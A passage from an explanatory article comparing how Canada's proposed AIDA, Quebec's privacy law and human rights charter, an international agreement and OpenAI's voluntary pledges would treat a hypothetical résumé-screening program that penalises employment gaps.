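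The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the agreement. Hugo Loiseau, the Sherbrooke political scientist on the 2023 panel, had expected the most powerful states to avoid limits on themselves, but this agreement would have required very little of them.

### A hiring program under each set of rules

Suppose a Toronto company makes a program that scores job applications and sells it to a chain of shops in Quebec. The program rejects 900 of the chain's 1,000 applications before anyone reads them. It marks applicants down for long gaps in employment, which affects more women than men.

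Under AIDA as amended, the program would have been a high-impact system because it made hiring decisions. AIDA would have covered the sale because it crossed a provincial border. The Toronto company would have had to look for the risk of bias against women, reduce it, keep records of how it did so and publish a description of the program. The chain, as the operator, would have had duties too. These duties would have applied whether or not any applicant complained.

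Quebec's privacy law puts the duty to explain automated decisions on the chain, which made them, rather than on the program's maker. The law affects the maker only indirectly, because the chain needs a program that can produce reasons. The chain must tell the 900 people that a computer alone rejected them. A woman who asks for the reasons should learn that the gap in her employment counted against her, and she can then put her case to someone able to review the decision. If a recruiter looks at each score and makes the decision, the chain does not have to give applicants this notice. Quebec's human rights charter forbids sex discrimination in hiring in both cases, but an applicant who never hears about the program has little reason to suspect discrimination.

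The Paris Call would not require anything of the Toronto company, which did not sign it. OpenAI has promised outside testing of its systems where appropriate, but even if the program runs on an OpenAI model, that promise does not require anyone to check how the model treats a gap in a résumé.
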